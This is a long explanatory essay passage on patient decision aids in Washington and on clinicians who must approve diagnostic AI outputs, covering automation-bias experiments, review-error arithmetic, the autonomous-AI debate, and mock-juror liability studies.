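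Use of decision aids in Washington is probably low, as it is nationally. Pope (2022) writes in *Patient Decision Aids Improve Patient Safety and Reduce Medical Liability Risk* that few American clinicians use them despite strong evidence that they work, and proposes that malpractice insurers offer a discount to those who do. If legal protection were a strong incentive by itself, use should be noticeably higher in Washington than in other states. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, applied stronger pressure by making shared decision making a condition of payment for several procedures, including implanted defibrillators, but most providers still didn't comply.

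Group Health, a health system in Washington, succeeded in getting decision aids to its patients. HFMA's *Partnerships and Value* lists the legal protection as one reason for this success. But Group Health also employed most of its doctors, so they had less to gain from unnecessary operations. It also tracked which surgical patients had not completed an aid and sent the reports to the heads of each specialty. The law's effect cannot be separated from the effects of these other factors.

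It is also unclear whether decision aids prevent lawsuits. In *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*, Durand, Moulton and colleagues (2015) reviewed the research and found too little evidence to tell. A later survey using hypothetical cases, *Does greater patient involvement in healthcare decision-making affect malpractice complaints?*, mentions only one study since that review. A signed acknowledgement might discourage a lawyer from taking a case, but court records would not show this effect.

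### Options the patient cannot see

A patient who can refuse every option in a decision aid still has no way of knowing which options it left out. Researchers looked for such gaps in 20 aids drawn at random from an international list of 337 that met the same standards Washington relies on. They mapped the choices in each aid as a decision tree and compared it with a logically complete tree. Twelve aids left out branches, and eight merged several options into one. The number of aids with ambiguous wording is six in the paper's abstract but twelve in its results section. One aid on preventing diabetes covered the drug metformin combined with lifestyle changes but not metformin alone. Another, written for men, included the statement that studies "don't show" that a supplement helps with urinary problems, which could mean that the studies found no benefit or that they were inconclusive.

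In one of the aids, patients entered their blood test results and then chose whether to take medication. Only patients who declined it saw further documents, which showed that "no medication" covered several options. Suppose the aid shows a man a 15 per cent risk of a heart attack over ten years without medication and a 10 per cent risk with it. "No medication" could mean changing nothing, changing his diet, exercising more, or both, but the 15 per cent applies only to changing nothing. If diet and exercise together would reduce his risk to 11 per cent, the medication is 5 percentage points better than changing nothing but only 1 point better than diet and exercise, an option he hasn't yet seen.

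He can choose either button, but he cannot add a third. His doctor could tell him about the missing option if the doctor thinks of it or the man suspects it exists. If he takes the medication and signs Washington's acknowledgement, he declares that he understands the available alternatives, although the aid showed him only two.

The sample was small, and the researchers called their results preliminary. The aids came from the international list, not Washington's, so such gaps may be less common in Washington-certified aids. Some merging of options is unavoidable, since an aid that showed every branch would be as hard to read as the consent forms it was supposed to improve on. But an aid can include a list of the merged options and a suggestion that patients ask about them.

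Some omissions may reflect the interests of whoever produces the aid. In *Shared decision making is a Preference-sensitive Formative Construct*, Dowie (2019) argues that providers who develop aids may filter out options they cannot or do not want to deliver. Sawicki cites research in which aids sponsored by government agencies and insurers emphasized the benefits of watchful waiting and the risks of surgery more than aids sponsored by academic institutions did. Watchful waiting is usually cheaper, but it may also be the better choice, so the difference doesn't show which group of aids was biased.

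The facts in an aid can mislead as well. In *Problem with patient decision aids*, Zadro, Traeger and colleagues examined online aids for muscle and joint pain. They accept that aids improve patients' knowledge, but argue that developers often present weak evidence in a biased way, which can support treatments of little value. They also doubt that existing guidelines for developers are enough to prevent this.

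Sawicki invents a patient, John, to show who bears the harm from such errors. His doctor's office sends him a booklet saying that "very few" men with a normal PSA result have prostate cancer. His result is normal, so he decides to wait five years before the next test. Three years later he has advanced cancer, and he learns that research available when he took the test suggested that up to 30 per cent of normal results may be wrong. The doctor did not write the booklet, and in 2012, when Sawicki was writing, patients had no legal remedy against the developers of a faulty aid. She wants aids to be regulated and patients to have a right to damages from the developers. Washington's statute has a certification system and protects the doctor, but it gives patients no claim against the developer.

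### Whether patients want the role

Some doctors object to shared decision making itself. The cardiologist Michel Accad, whom Dowie quotes, says it diffuses responsibility, and therefore accountability, for medical decisions. He thinks it encourages a "hands off" attitude in doctors and forces patients and their families into a role they can't carry out and don't want.

Elwyn, who edits a commercial set of such tools, is more sympathetic in *Expecting too much of "patient decision aids"*. He thinks people were wrong to expect that handing out aids would produce shared decisions. Most patients don't feel comfortable deciding alone, and an aid can only inform them and prepare them for a discussion. Clinicians have reasons to avoid that discussion. They worry that it takes time and that patients will doubt their expertise, and some may lose income when better-informed patients decline a procedure.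 Elwyn still expects patients to welcome well-designed aids that arrive at the right moment, and he wants more certification of the kind Washington has.

The best evidence on how decision aids affect patients is the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), which covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. Compared with usual care, aids raised knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used an aid were 1.94 times as likely to understand the risks accurately, so if 30 in 100 would do so with usual care, about 58 would with an aid. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. The reviewers rated the evidence as high-certainty for knowledge and risk perception, and moderate-certainty for choices that matched patients' values.

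These results count against part of Accad's objection. Patients who used an aid were 28 per cent less likely to leave the decision to the clinician, which suggests that some will take on the role if they get help. They felt better informed and clearer about their values, and they regretted their decisions no more than other patients did. Using an aid during a consultation added only a minute and a half, so doctors' worries about time look exaggerated, at least for the conversation.

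Better-informed patients don't necessarily share decisions, though, because a patient can learn a lot from a video and then have much the same short conversation with the surgeon. Lane-Fall (2019), in *Decision aids are a solution, but to which problem?*, complains that people often misrepresent an earlier version of the Cochrane review. In that version, patients who used decision aids were no more satisfied with the decision process than patients under usual care, and the aids had no significant effect on "facilitating shared decision-making".

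The 2024 review calls for more research on whether patients stick with the option they chose, on costs, and on resource use, but it does not list lawsuits as an outcome. It compares aids with usual care, which in some trials meant no information at all, so an aid with a missing branch could still do much better. The trials therefore cannot test Accad's point about accountability. In Washington, "diffuses" may be the wrong word, because the doctor keeps the duty to inform the patient, while the patient bears more of the risk of being unable to prove that the doctor neglected it.

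### What this implies for AI sign-off

A patient can choose better because of the information in a decision aid and still be worse off in court because she signed for it. The same could happen to people who approve AI outputs. Suppose a hospital gives reviewers a checklist, shows that it helps them catch more errors, and then has them sign a statement that they have compared each summary with the original letter. The checklist is worth having, but its success doesn't justify a legal presumption that every signed review was careful, since a reviewer who had to get through 200 summaries that day would have signed the same statement. As in Ruth's case, a court can consider the checklist as evidence without raising the standard of proof.

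The Washington law gives the acknowledgement its stronger effect only if somebody independent has approved the material the patient saw, and that condition does seem worth copying. Lawmakers could likewise give a reviewer's approval little legal weight unless an outside body had examined the review screen. That body would have to check for omissions as well as errors, including whether the reviewer can open the source document and see the threshold the system used. The hospital would also need to keep a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it, because a log entry that reads "approved" records even less than Washington's acknowledgement does.

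Washington's rule on unused aids is a poor model for AI sign-off. The doctor decides whether to use an aid, gets the stronger defence if the patient signs, and can't be criticised in court for not offering one. An employer who buys an AI tool has similar control over how staff review its outputs. If a hospital could have shown its reviewers the original letters but chose not to, both the patient and a reviewer facing blame for a false diagnosis should be able to use that as evidence.

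## Doctors who must approve diagnostic AI

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a critique in the BMJ, opens with an endocrinologist who sees a thyroid nodule on ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing the biopsy. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's treatment starts late and she may be liable for the delay.

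A doctor has more to fear from dismissing a correct warning than from accepting a false one. Few patients would sue over a biopsy that found nothing, but if a cancer is missed, there is a record that the doctor dismissed the tool's warning. Experiments with mock jurors have tested how much that record matters. A cautious doctor may therefore accept warnings she doubts, exposing patients to unnecessary biopsies. Still, it is reasonable to require some extra work to override a warning, because the tool may have detected something she missed.

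A doctor who must approve an AI tool's result can see the scan and change the result, but she probably can't change how suspicious a nodule must look before the tool flags it. If the developer sets that threshold low, the tool will miss fewer cancers but flag more cysts, and each doctor will have to deal with the false alarms one patient at a time.

### Who has to show that the tool is safe

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that approval rules shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. The idea of a human in the loop comes from engineering and appeals to regulators because it seems to offer safety without slowing the spread of useful tools. But it relies on doctors who are already short of time to catch errors in systems they can't inspect. The rule also covers very different products. Regulators treat diagnostic software for radiology as a medical device, whereas hospitals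 often build their own risk scores for emergency departments, and GPs use general-purpose chatbots, in many cases without regulation. For some of these tools, the doctor's approval may be the only outside check.

An endocrinologist who reads thyroid scans was already answerable for her readings before her hospital bought an AI tool, but now she must also supervise the tool. If a regulator or hospital accepts the tool on the understanding that a doctor will review every output, the developer doesn't have to show that it is safe without that review. To that extent, responsibility shifts in the strong sense, because the doctor takes on a burden that the developer escapes.

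It is less clear whether the developer escapes liability. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, the developer of a flawed system can be liable alongside the doctor who made the final decision.

In their Lancet viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues call the human in the loop "symbolic reassurance". They argue that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single doctor could, and that current governance makes individuals responsible while hiding the part institutions play. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's view that everyone who contributes to an unjust process shares responsibility for changing it. They also think that requiring constant review is unrealistic in poorer countries, where one clinician may have a very large number of patients, and that it may even increase the risk. A clinic with one doctor and 150 patients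 a day would have to give up the tool or approve its outputs unread.

There is some evidence that doctors feel this pressure. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, spoke to 40 clinicians, administrators and developers in one NHS trust. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, yet relied on outputs whose reasoning they couldn't follow. These are perceptions from one trust and don't show who would lose in court. Christopher Myers, a business school professor, calls the burden on physicians "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025).

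Careful review also uses up the time that a tool is supposed to save. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, says clinicians may have to check outputs less carefully to get the benefit. One doctor interviewed for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* said, "I simply wouldn't check it anymore". A colleague was less worried, because in their department an assistant and a senior physician both review the findings.

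### An AI for heart sounds that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice that a diagnostic AI was malfunctioning. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were supervised residents. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI. Participants were told that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation.

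In fact, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten were correct, six of the second ten, five of the third, and none of the last. In the final block, the sound and the on-screen image came from different recordings, which should have made the fault easier to notice.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI they were checking, which scored 90 per cent. In later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The researchers could make this second comparison because half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers didn't decline significantly, so tiredness or harder recordings probably don't explain much of the fall.

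In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so participants could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. They rejected 58 per cent of the recommendations, not much better than the 50 per cent they would have rejected by tossing a coin.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18. So people can reject quite a few bad outputs without realising that the system has broken down. This would matter a lot in a hospital, because a doctor who thinks she has seen a few isolated mistakes will correct them and carry on, while one who suspects a fault might get the tool switched off.

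The experiment was artificial. A doctor in a clinic would have had the patient's symptoms and vital signs to go on, but would also have been busier and more tired. Real tools are also unlikely to go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline could be harder to spot. Experience made no difference to the results, but only 11 participants were experienced physicians.

### Judging first

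Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a task so that people have to think for themselves. It should reduce automation bias, because the reviewer has already looked at the evidence and has an opinion to defend. Schlicker and colleagues expected the participants who judged first to catch more errors.

In the final block, participants who judged the recordings before seeing the recommendation got 52 per cent right, against 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. The difference is about one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely, so this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it doesn't suggest that judging first helps.

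The confidence ratings may explain why. People who judged first became less sure of their initial answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Across both groups, trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 per cent led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

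Given that figure, deferring to the AI was sensible. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of cases, the AI in 96 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 224 times, and the AI will be right in 192 of those. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50 per cent, they will disagree 500 times and the doctor will be right in 400 of those. She should then stop deferring to the AI, but she can't tell from the disagreements themselves which situation she is in. She would need to find out how some of the cases ended. The participants never learned the correct answers, and in practice a doctor may learn them months later or not at all.

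Schlicker and colleagues think judging first could still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though each case would take longer.

### Wrong advice and better results

Other experiments have found that doctors struggle to filter out bad advice. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes one in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using sometimes inaccurate advice and could not effectively tell the bad advice from the good. The researchers recommend showing how uncertain the advice is and teaching physicians a system's limits before they use it. They also say that developers can at least redesign an AI system, whereas nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another.

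Training may not be enough, however. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of physicians who had learned how to use AI and were free to ignore it. According to Patel's summary in the newsletter AI-Rx, they worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three cases. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, and those with error-free suggestions scored 84.9 per cent.

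Patel's conclusion that this is "a neurobiology problem" goes well beyond the evidence. The comparison group had good advice, so the gap includes both the harm from the errors and the help that the group given flawed advice missed. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. The tool was also wrong in half of its cases, and few hospitals would keep one that erred so often.

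The best results for doctors working with AI come from breast cancer screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported or conventional mammogram reading. Khaberni's *الذكاء الاصطناعي في الطب.. مساعدة أم أخطاء جديدة؟* reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5 for conventional reading, and cut radiologists' reading workload by about 44 per cent. A follow-up published in 2026 put sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, at 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. There was no important increase in false positives, and no more cancers than usual appeared between screening rounds.

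The trial involved real patients, which makes it much more convincing than a laboratory test. But it compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. If they had accepted every false alarm, false positives would probably have risen, so they must have dismissed at least some. It is unknown how many cancers they would have found by following the AI every time.

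In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read heart scans with and without AI. With AI, four of them detected about 5.5 percentage points more of the severe cases and read faster. The researchers excluded the fifth, who had been performing poorly and didn't improve, from this figure after seeing the results. The study also mostly shows AI correcting doctors, so it provides limited evidence on whether doctors can correct the AI, as a sign-off rule requires.

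### When review removes more errors than it adds

A doctor who reviews an AI's outputs can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. The doctor who must approve its outputs corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but wrongly overrides 19 of the 950 correct outputs, or 2 per cent. The total number of errors falls from 50 to 39, made up of 20 she missed and 19 she introduced. The table shows how the total changes with the number of errors she catches, assuming she still makes 19 wrongful overrides.

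| AI errors caught | AI errors missed | Errors added by the doctor | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 (90%) | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| 30 (60%) | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 19 (38%) | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 10 (20%) | 40 | 19 | 59 |

If the doctor catches 38 per cent of the AI's errors, review does no good, and if she catches a smaller share, it does harm. More generally, review helps only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors that the doctor catches and *f* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides.

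A doctor's review is less likely to reduce total errors as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in only 10 of 1,000 cases and the doctor overrides 2 per cent of its correct outputs, she adds about 20 errors. Even if she caught all 10 of the AI's mistakes, the total would rise from 10 to about 20. Doctors may override less often once they know a tool is good, but they are then likely to catch fewer of its errors too.

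The heart-sound experiment gives some idea of how large *f* can be. In the first block, the AI was wrong on 10 per cent of recordings and the participants on about 18.5 per cent. Even if the participants accepted all of the AI's errors, they must also have rejected correct recommendations in about 8.5 per cent of cases, which is more than 9 per cent of the correct recommendations. Experienced doctors with a patient in front of them might do much better, but 2 per cent is not an especially pessimistic assumption.

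An error count also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. If the 30 errors the doctor catches are missed cancers and the 19 she adds are unnecessary follow-up scans, she does far more good than the drop from 50 to 39 suggests. If she mostly cancels needless biopsies but occasionally dismisses a real cancer, her review might do harm even though the total fell.

The doctor has signed all 39 remaining errors, including the 20 that began with the AI. The 30 errors she caught are much less visible, because patients don't complain about mistakes that never reached them. Without the approval rule, there would have been 50 errors, and the hospital or the developer would have had to explain them. So the rule can be good for patients and still unfair to the doctor.

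### The case for removing the doctor

If review can make a good AI worse, perhaps some tasks shouldn't have a reviewer. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and his son Neal Khosla argue that AI alone is likely to do better than doctors, with or without AI, at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect it to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. In an interview in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says, in line with the arithmetic above, that if an AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to find one.

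The JAMA paper's main evidence on human review is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, described in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Combining people and AI improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made its results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. The JAMA paper attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among experts. It adds that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, so that their corrections get worse over time.

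Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* appears to describe the same 52-study review. It reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI. A hospital without AI would therefore gain by giving its doctors one, but adding doctors to check an AI that is already good might not improve results.

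The evidence that AI alone is already better is more mixed than the JAMA article's conclusion suggests. In one of its examples, OpenAI's o3 model named the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent, but they were tested on a subset of 302 cases. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as doctors usually can. A 2023 trial with real patients is more persuasive, although it tested a narrow task with a measurable target. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

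Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol said their claim "remains unproven" for this reason. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, also objects that many of the studies weren't blinded. He cites research in which most patients failed to communicate effectively with a chatbot and so didn't benefit from its knowledge. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction is about the next four years.

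Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that improving a measurable step of care doesn't always help the patient. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. This is a good reason to measure outcomes, but less of an argument against removing the doctor, because clinicians in the trial still made the decisions. Emanuel and colleagues would expect that arrangement to produce disappointing results.

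Robert Wachter, whose book about AI in medicine prompted Emanuel to look into the subject, agrees that people sometimes make a machine's result worse. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he objects that the JAMA essay leaves out everything else that doctors bring to a consultation. He compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs after the invention of automatic doors because they also took in parcels and listened to complaints. That may justify keeping doctors, but it doesn't justify making them approve every diagnosis. Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, doubts that the human side of cancer care always needs an oncologist, since a nurse with a good bedside manner might do it better.

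The argument from answerability doesn't depend on accuracy. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports on an article in which two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, repeat it. But it does not follow that a doctor must approve each output. A hospital's medical director could answer for an autonomous tool's results, investigate complaints and order corrections without having seen every case.

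Both camps have something to gain. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI-based online clinic that Neal Khosla runs. Doctors have their jobs and authority to protect. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a Sermo survey in which 99 per cent of physicians said they should have the final say over AI recommendations. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has joined the debate too, saying that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", according to *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026).

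Some narrow tools already work without a doctor's approval of each output. Khaberni describes an autonomous system that screens diabetics for eye disease in primary care without a retina specialist present. It detected 87.2 per cent of cases in a prospective trial. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, which tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and within them the patient can follow the system's instructions without waiting for a signature. This almost reverses ordinary sign-off, because the doctor controls part of the framing but doesn't review each output. The arrangement suits insulin well because blood sugar soon shows whether a dose was right, feedback that a thyroid nodule doesn't provide.

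Removing the doctor would also remove the person who currently takes the blame. Emanuel says that nobody has settled who would be responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes, and he expects the public to forgive deaths caused by machines less readily than deaths caused by people. Epocrates points out that American rules on payment, regulation and liability are still based on human supervision. A hospital might therefore keep having a doctor review AI outputs even if this made care slightly worse.

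### What the critics would do instead

Most critics of universal approval would keep human review but have developers and hospitals do more of the work that the rule currently leaves to the doctor, beginning with testing. Nicholson Price, whose proposals The Regulatory Review summarises, would eventually have regulators evaluate medical AI as an independent tool that must work without constant supervision. In the meantime, he wants clinicians who review outputs to have clear and limited roles, with training and support. The FDA has published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

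Testing diagnostic AI without a reviewer would stop developers from relying on the doctor to make up for a weak product. But requiring every tool to pass such a test could keep out some useful ones. Suppose doctors working alone would make 80 errors in 1,000 cases, while an AI would make 50 and a reviewer would bring that down to 39. Using the AI with a reviewer would be an improvement, even if 50 errors were too many for the AI to pass on its own. It would make more sense to test each tool with and without a reviewer, and to require a doctor's approval only where it reduces harm.

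Testing before use can't reveal a fault that develops later. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share accountability with doctors, partly because they are in a better position to detect such faults. Suppose a software update raises the share of thyroid nodules that a tool flags from 8 to 14 per cent. A doctor who scans 25 patients a week will see three or four flags instead of two and probably not find that unusual. A hospital group with 2,000 scans a week will see 280 instead of 160. These counts won't show whether the extra flags are wrong, so somebody also has to review a sample of cases once the biopsy results are known. Schlicker and colleagues would also like the tools to show how uncertain their results are, which would help doctors decide where to look closely.

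Hospitals also need to count how many tools they have given each doctor. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, warns that one workflow may include several tools, each with its own biases and limitations. It also warns that clinicians are turning into "janitors" who clean up after language models. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that doctors set aside time to practise without AI. This would be sensible if their employers expect them to catch the AI's errors, but it would take up more of their time.

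Abulibdeh and colleagues call for more than better testing and monitoring. They want doctors to treat the AI as one input to a clinical discussion, and they want liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. They also want community-owned bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, which would let people outside the hospital contest the framing. An individual doctor can rarely do that.

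Shifting all of the liability to the hospital would be a mistake if it protected a doctor who approved outputs without looking at them. But a hospital that had to pay for the 20 AI errors its doctor missed would have good reason to find out why she missed them. It could then give her more time or stop using the tool, neither of which she can do herself. A hospital seldom benefits from a wrong diagnosis, whereas an insurer can save money when its doctors sign a wrongful denial.

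## How mock jurors assign blame to doctors who use AI

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured her. The duty is rarely disputed once treatment has begun. A doctor breaches it by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same situation. In the United States, lay jurors usually decide whether that happened, after hearing experts hired by each side. If a radiologist approves an AI tool's mistaken "no bleeding" result, the jury will ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed.

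### Suing the doctor or the developer

The developer is usually harder to sue than the doctor. The patient may not know which tool the hospital used, and would need experts to show what was wrong with the software and how it led to the injury. In a case against the doctor, another radiologist can look at the scan and testify that the bleed was visible. Stanford HAI notes that legal risk depends partly on how easily a model can be explained in court and how much humans take part in the decision.

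The developer can also blame the doctor. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. An AI developer could argue that it told the radiologist about the tool's limits and that she was responsible for the rest. This would not excuse a defective design or a poor warning, and courts have not settled how far the doctrine extends to software. But developers already write labels that would support the argument. *How, for whom, and in what contexts will artificial intelligence be adopted*, an interview study of pathology, cites an analysis which found that nearly half of the FDA-approved machine-learning tools it examined were assistive, with statements that stressed the clinician's responsibility for the final decision or limited reliance on the tool. *Explainability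 matters* (2025) argues that keeping a human user in control narrows the liability of designers and manufacturers. If courts agree, sign-off shifts responsibility in the strong sense, because it gives the developer a defence.

### How much checking is reasonable

Courts often use the Learned Hand formula to judge whether someone took enough care. A party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose five more minutes on each scan would cost $20 and prevent a $500,000 loss in one of every 5,000 scans. The expected loss is then $100 per scan, which is more than $20, so skipping the five minutes is negligent. But if the hospital's schedule allows only two minutes per scan, the hospital seems more negligent than the radiologist.

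Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the Hand formula fails when a tool detects patterns no human can see. Checking its output by eye would take unlimited effort, so *B*, the burden of precautions, would be infinite and the doctor would never be negligent. This is a bit too strong, since a doctor can often check a suspicious result with another test. Htin's more convincing worry is that because nobody has settled how much checking is reasonable, courts may reason backwards from the accident and conclude that someone must have failed to take care.

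The overseer then becomes a "liability sponge". One of Htin's examples is the safety driver of an Uber test car. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin would instead presume that the developer was negligent when an AI causes an unexplained harm, unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. A hospital would be negligent if it had a doctor oversee an AI without designing the job around what people can do.

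### When a radiologist rejects a correct warning

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagrees with AI. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, they gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One didn't mention AI, and in the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, with or without information about its error rate. These are results from the brain-bleed case:

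| Version of the case | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants knew its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every scenario. Compared with having no AI, the share of participants who supported her fell by more than 15 percentage points when she disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged the bleed. It rose by at most about six points when she agreed with an AI that had also missed it, and that increase could be due to chance.

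The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans marked clear by the AI that actually contain an abnormality. This figure may have helped the radiologist by making the bleed seem easy to miss. A doctor who dismissed a warning would want jurors to know the false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and a tool catches 95 per cent of the bleeds but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other scans. It will flag about 48 scans with bleeds and 95 without, so roughly two in three warnings are false. A juror who hears only that the tool catches 95 per cent of bleeds could easily think it reckless to dismiss a warning. Bernstein says people who know that AI makes errors have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. He suspects that many people otherwise think of AI as "magic".

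Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the same team's 2026 follow-up. In the case presented to mock jurors, an AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's warning. In the other, she read it both before and after the warning. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient in the single-read version, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) in the double-read version.

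The extra reading changed neither the diagnosis nor the injury, and a harsh juror could have blamed the radiologist more for missing the bleed twice. Participants may have given her credit for the extra effort or for forming her own opinion first, but the experiment can't separate the two. The experiment also doesn't show that double reading makes patients safer, and in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart sounds, judging first did not help participants catch the AI's errors. A hospital that introduced double reading could therefore reduce its doctors' legal risk without reducing missed bleeds. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading helps the doctor when the AI misses the abnormality too.

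### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Legal scholars had expected doctors to be safest if they kept to standard care. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the view that the safest use of medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool" for decisions doctors would make anyway. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. They excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results were similar when they included everyone.

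In the study's scenario, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose is either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants read one of the four versions and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher score means less risk of liability.

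Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments. (The paper prints one of the physicians' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

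| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice, gave standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Accepted advice, gave nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
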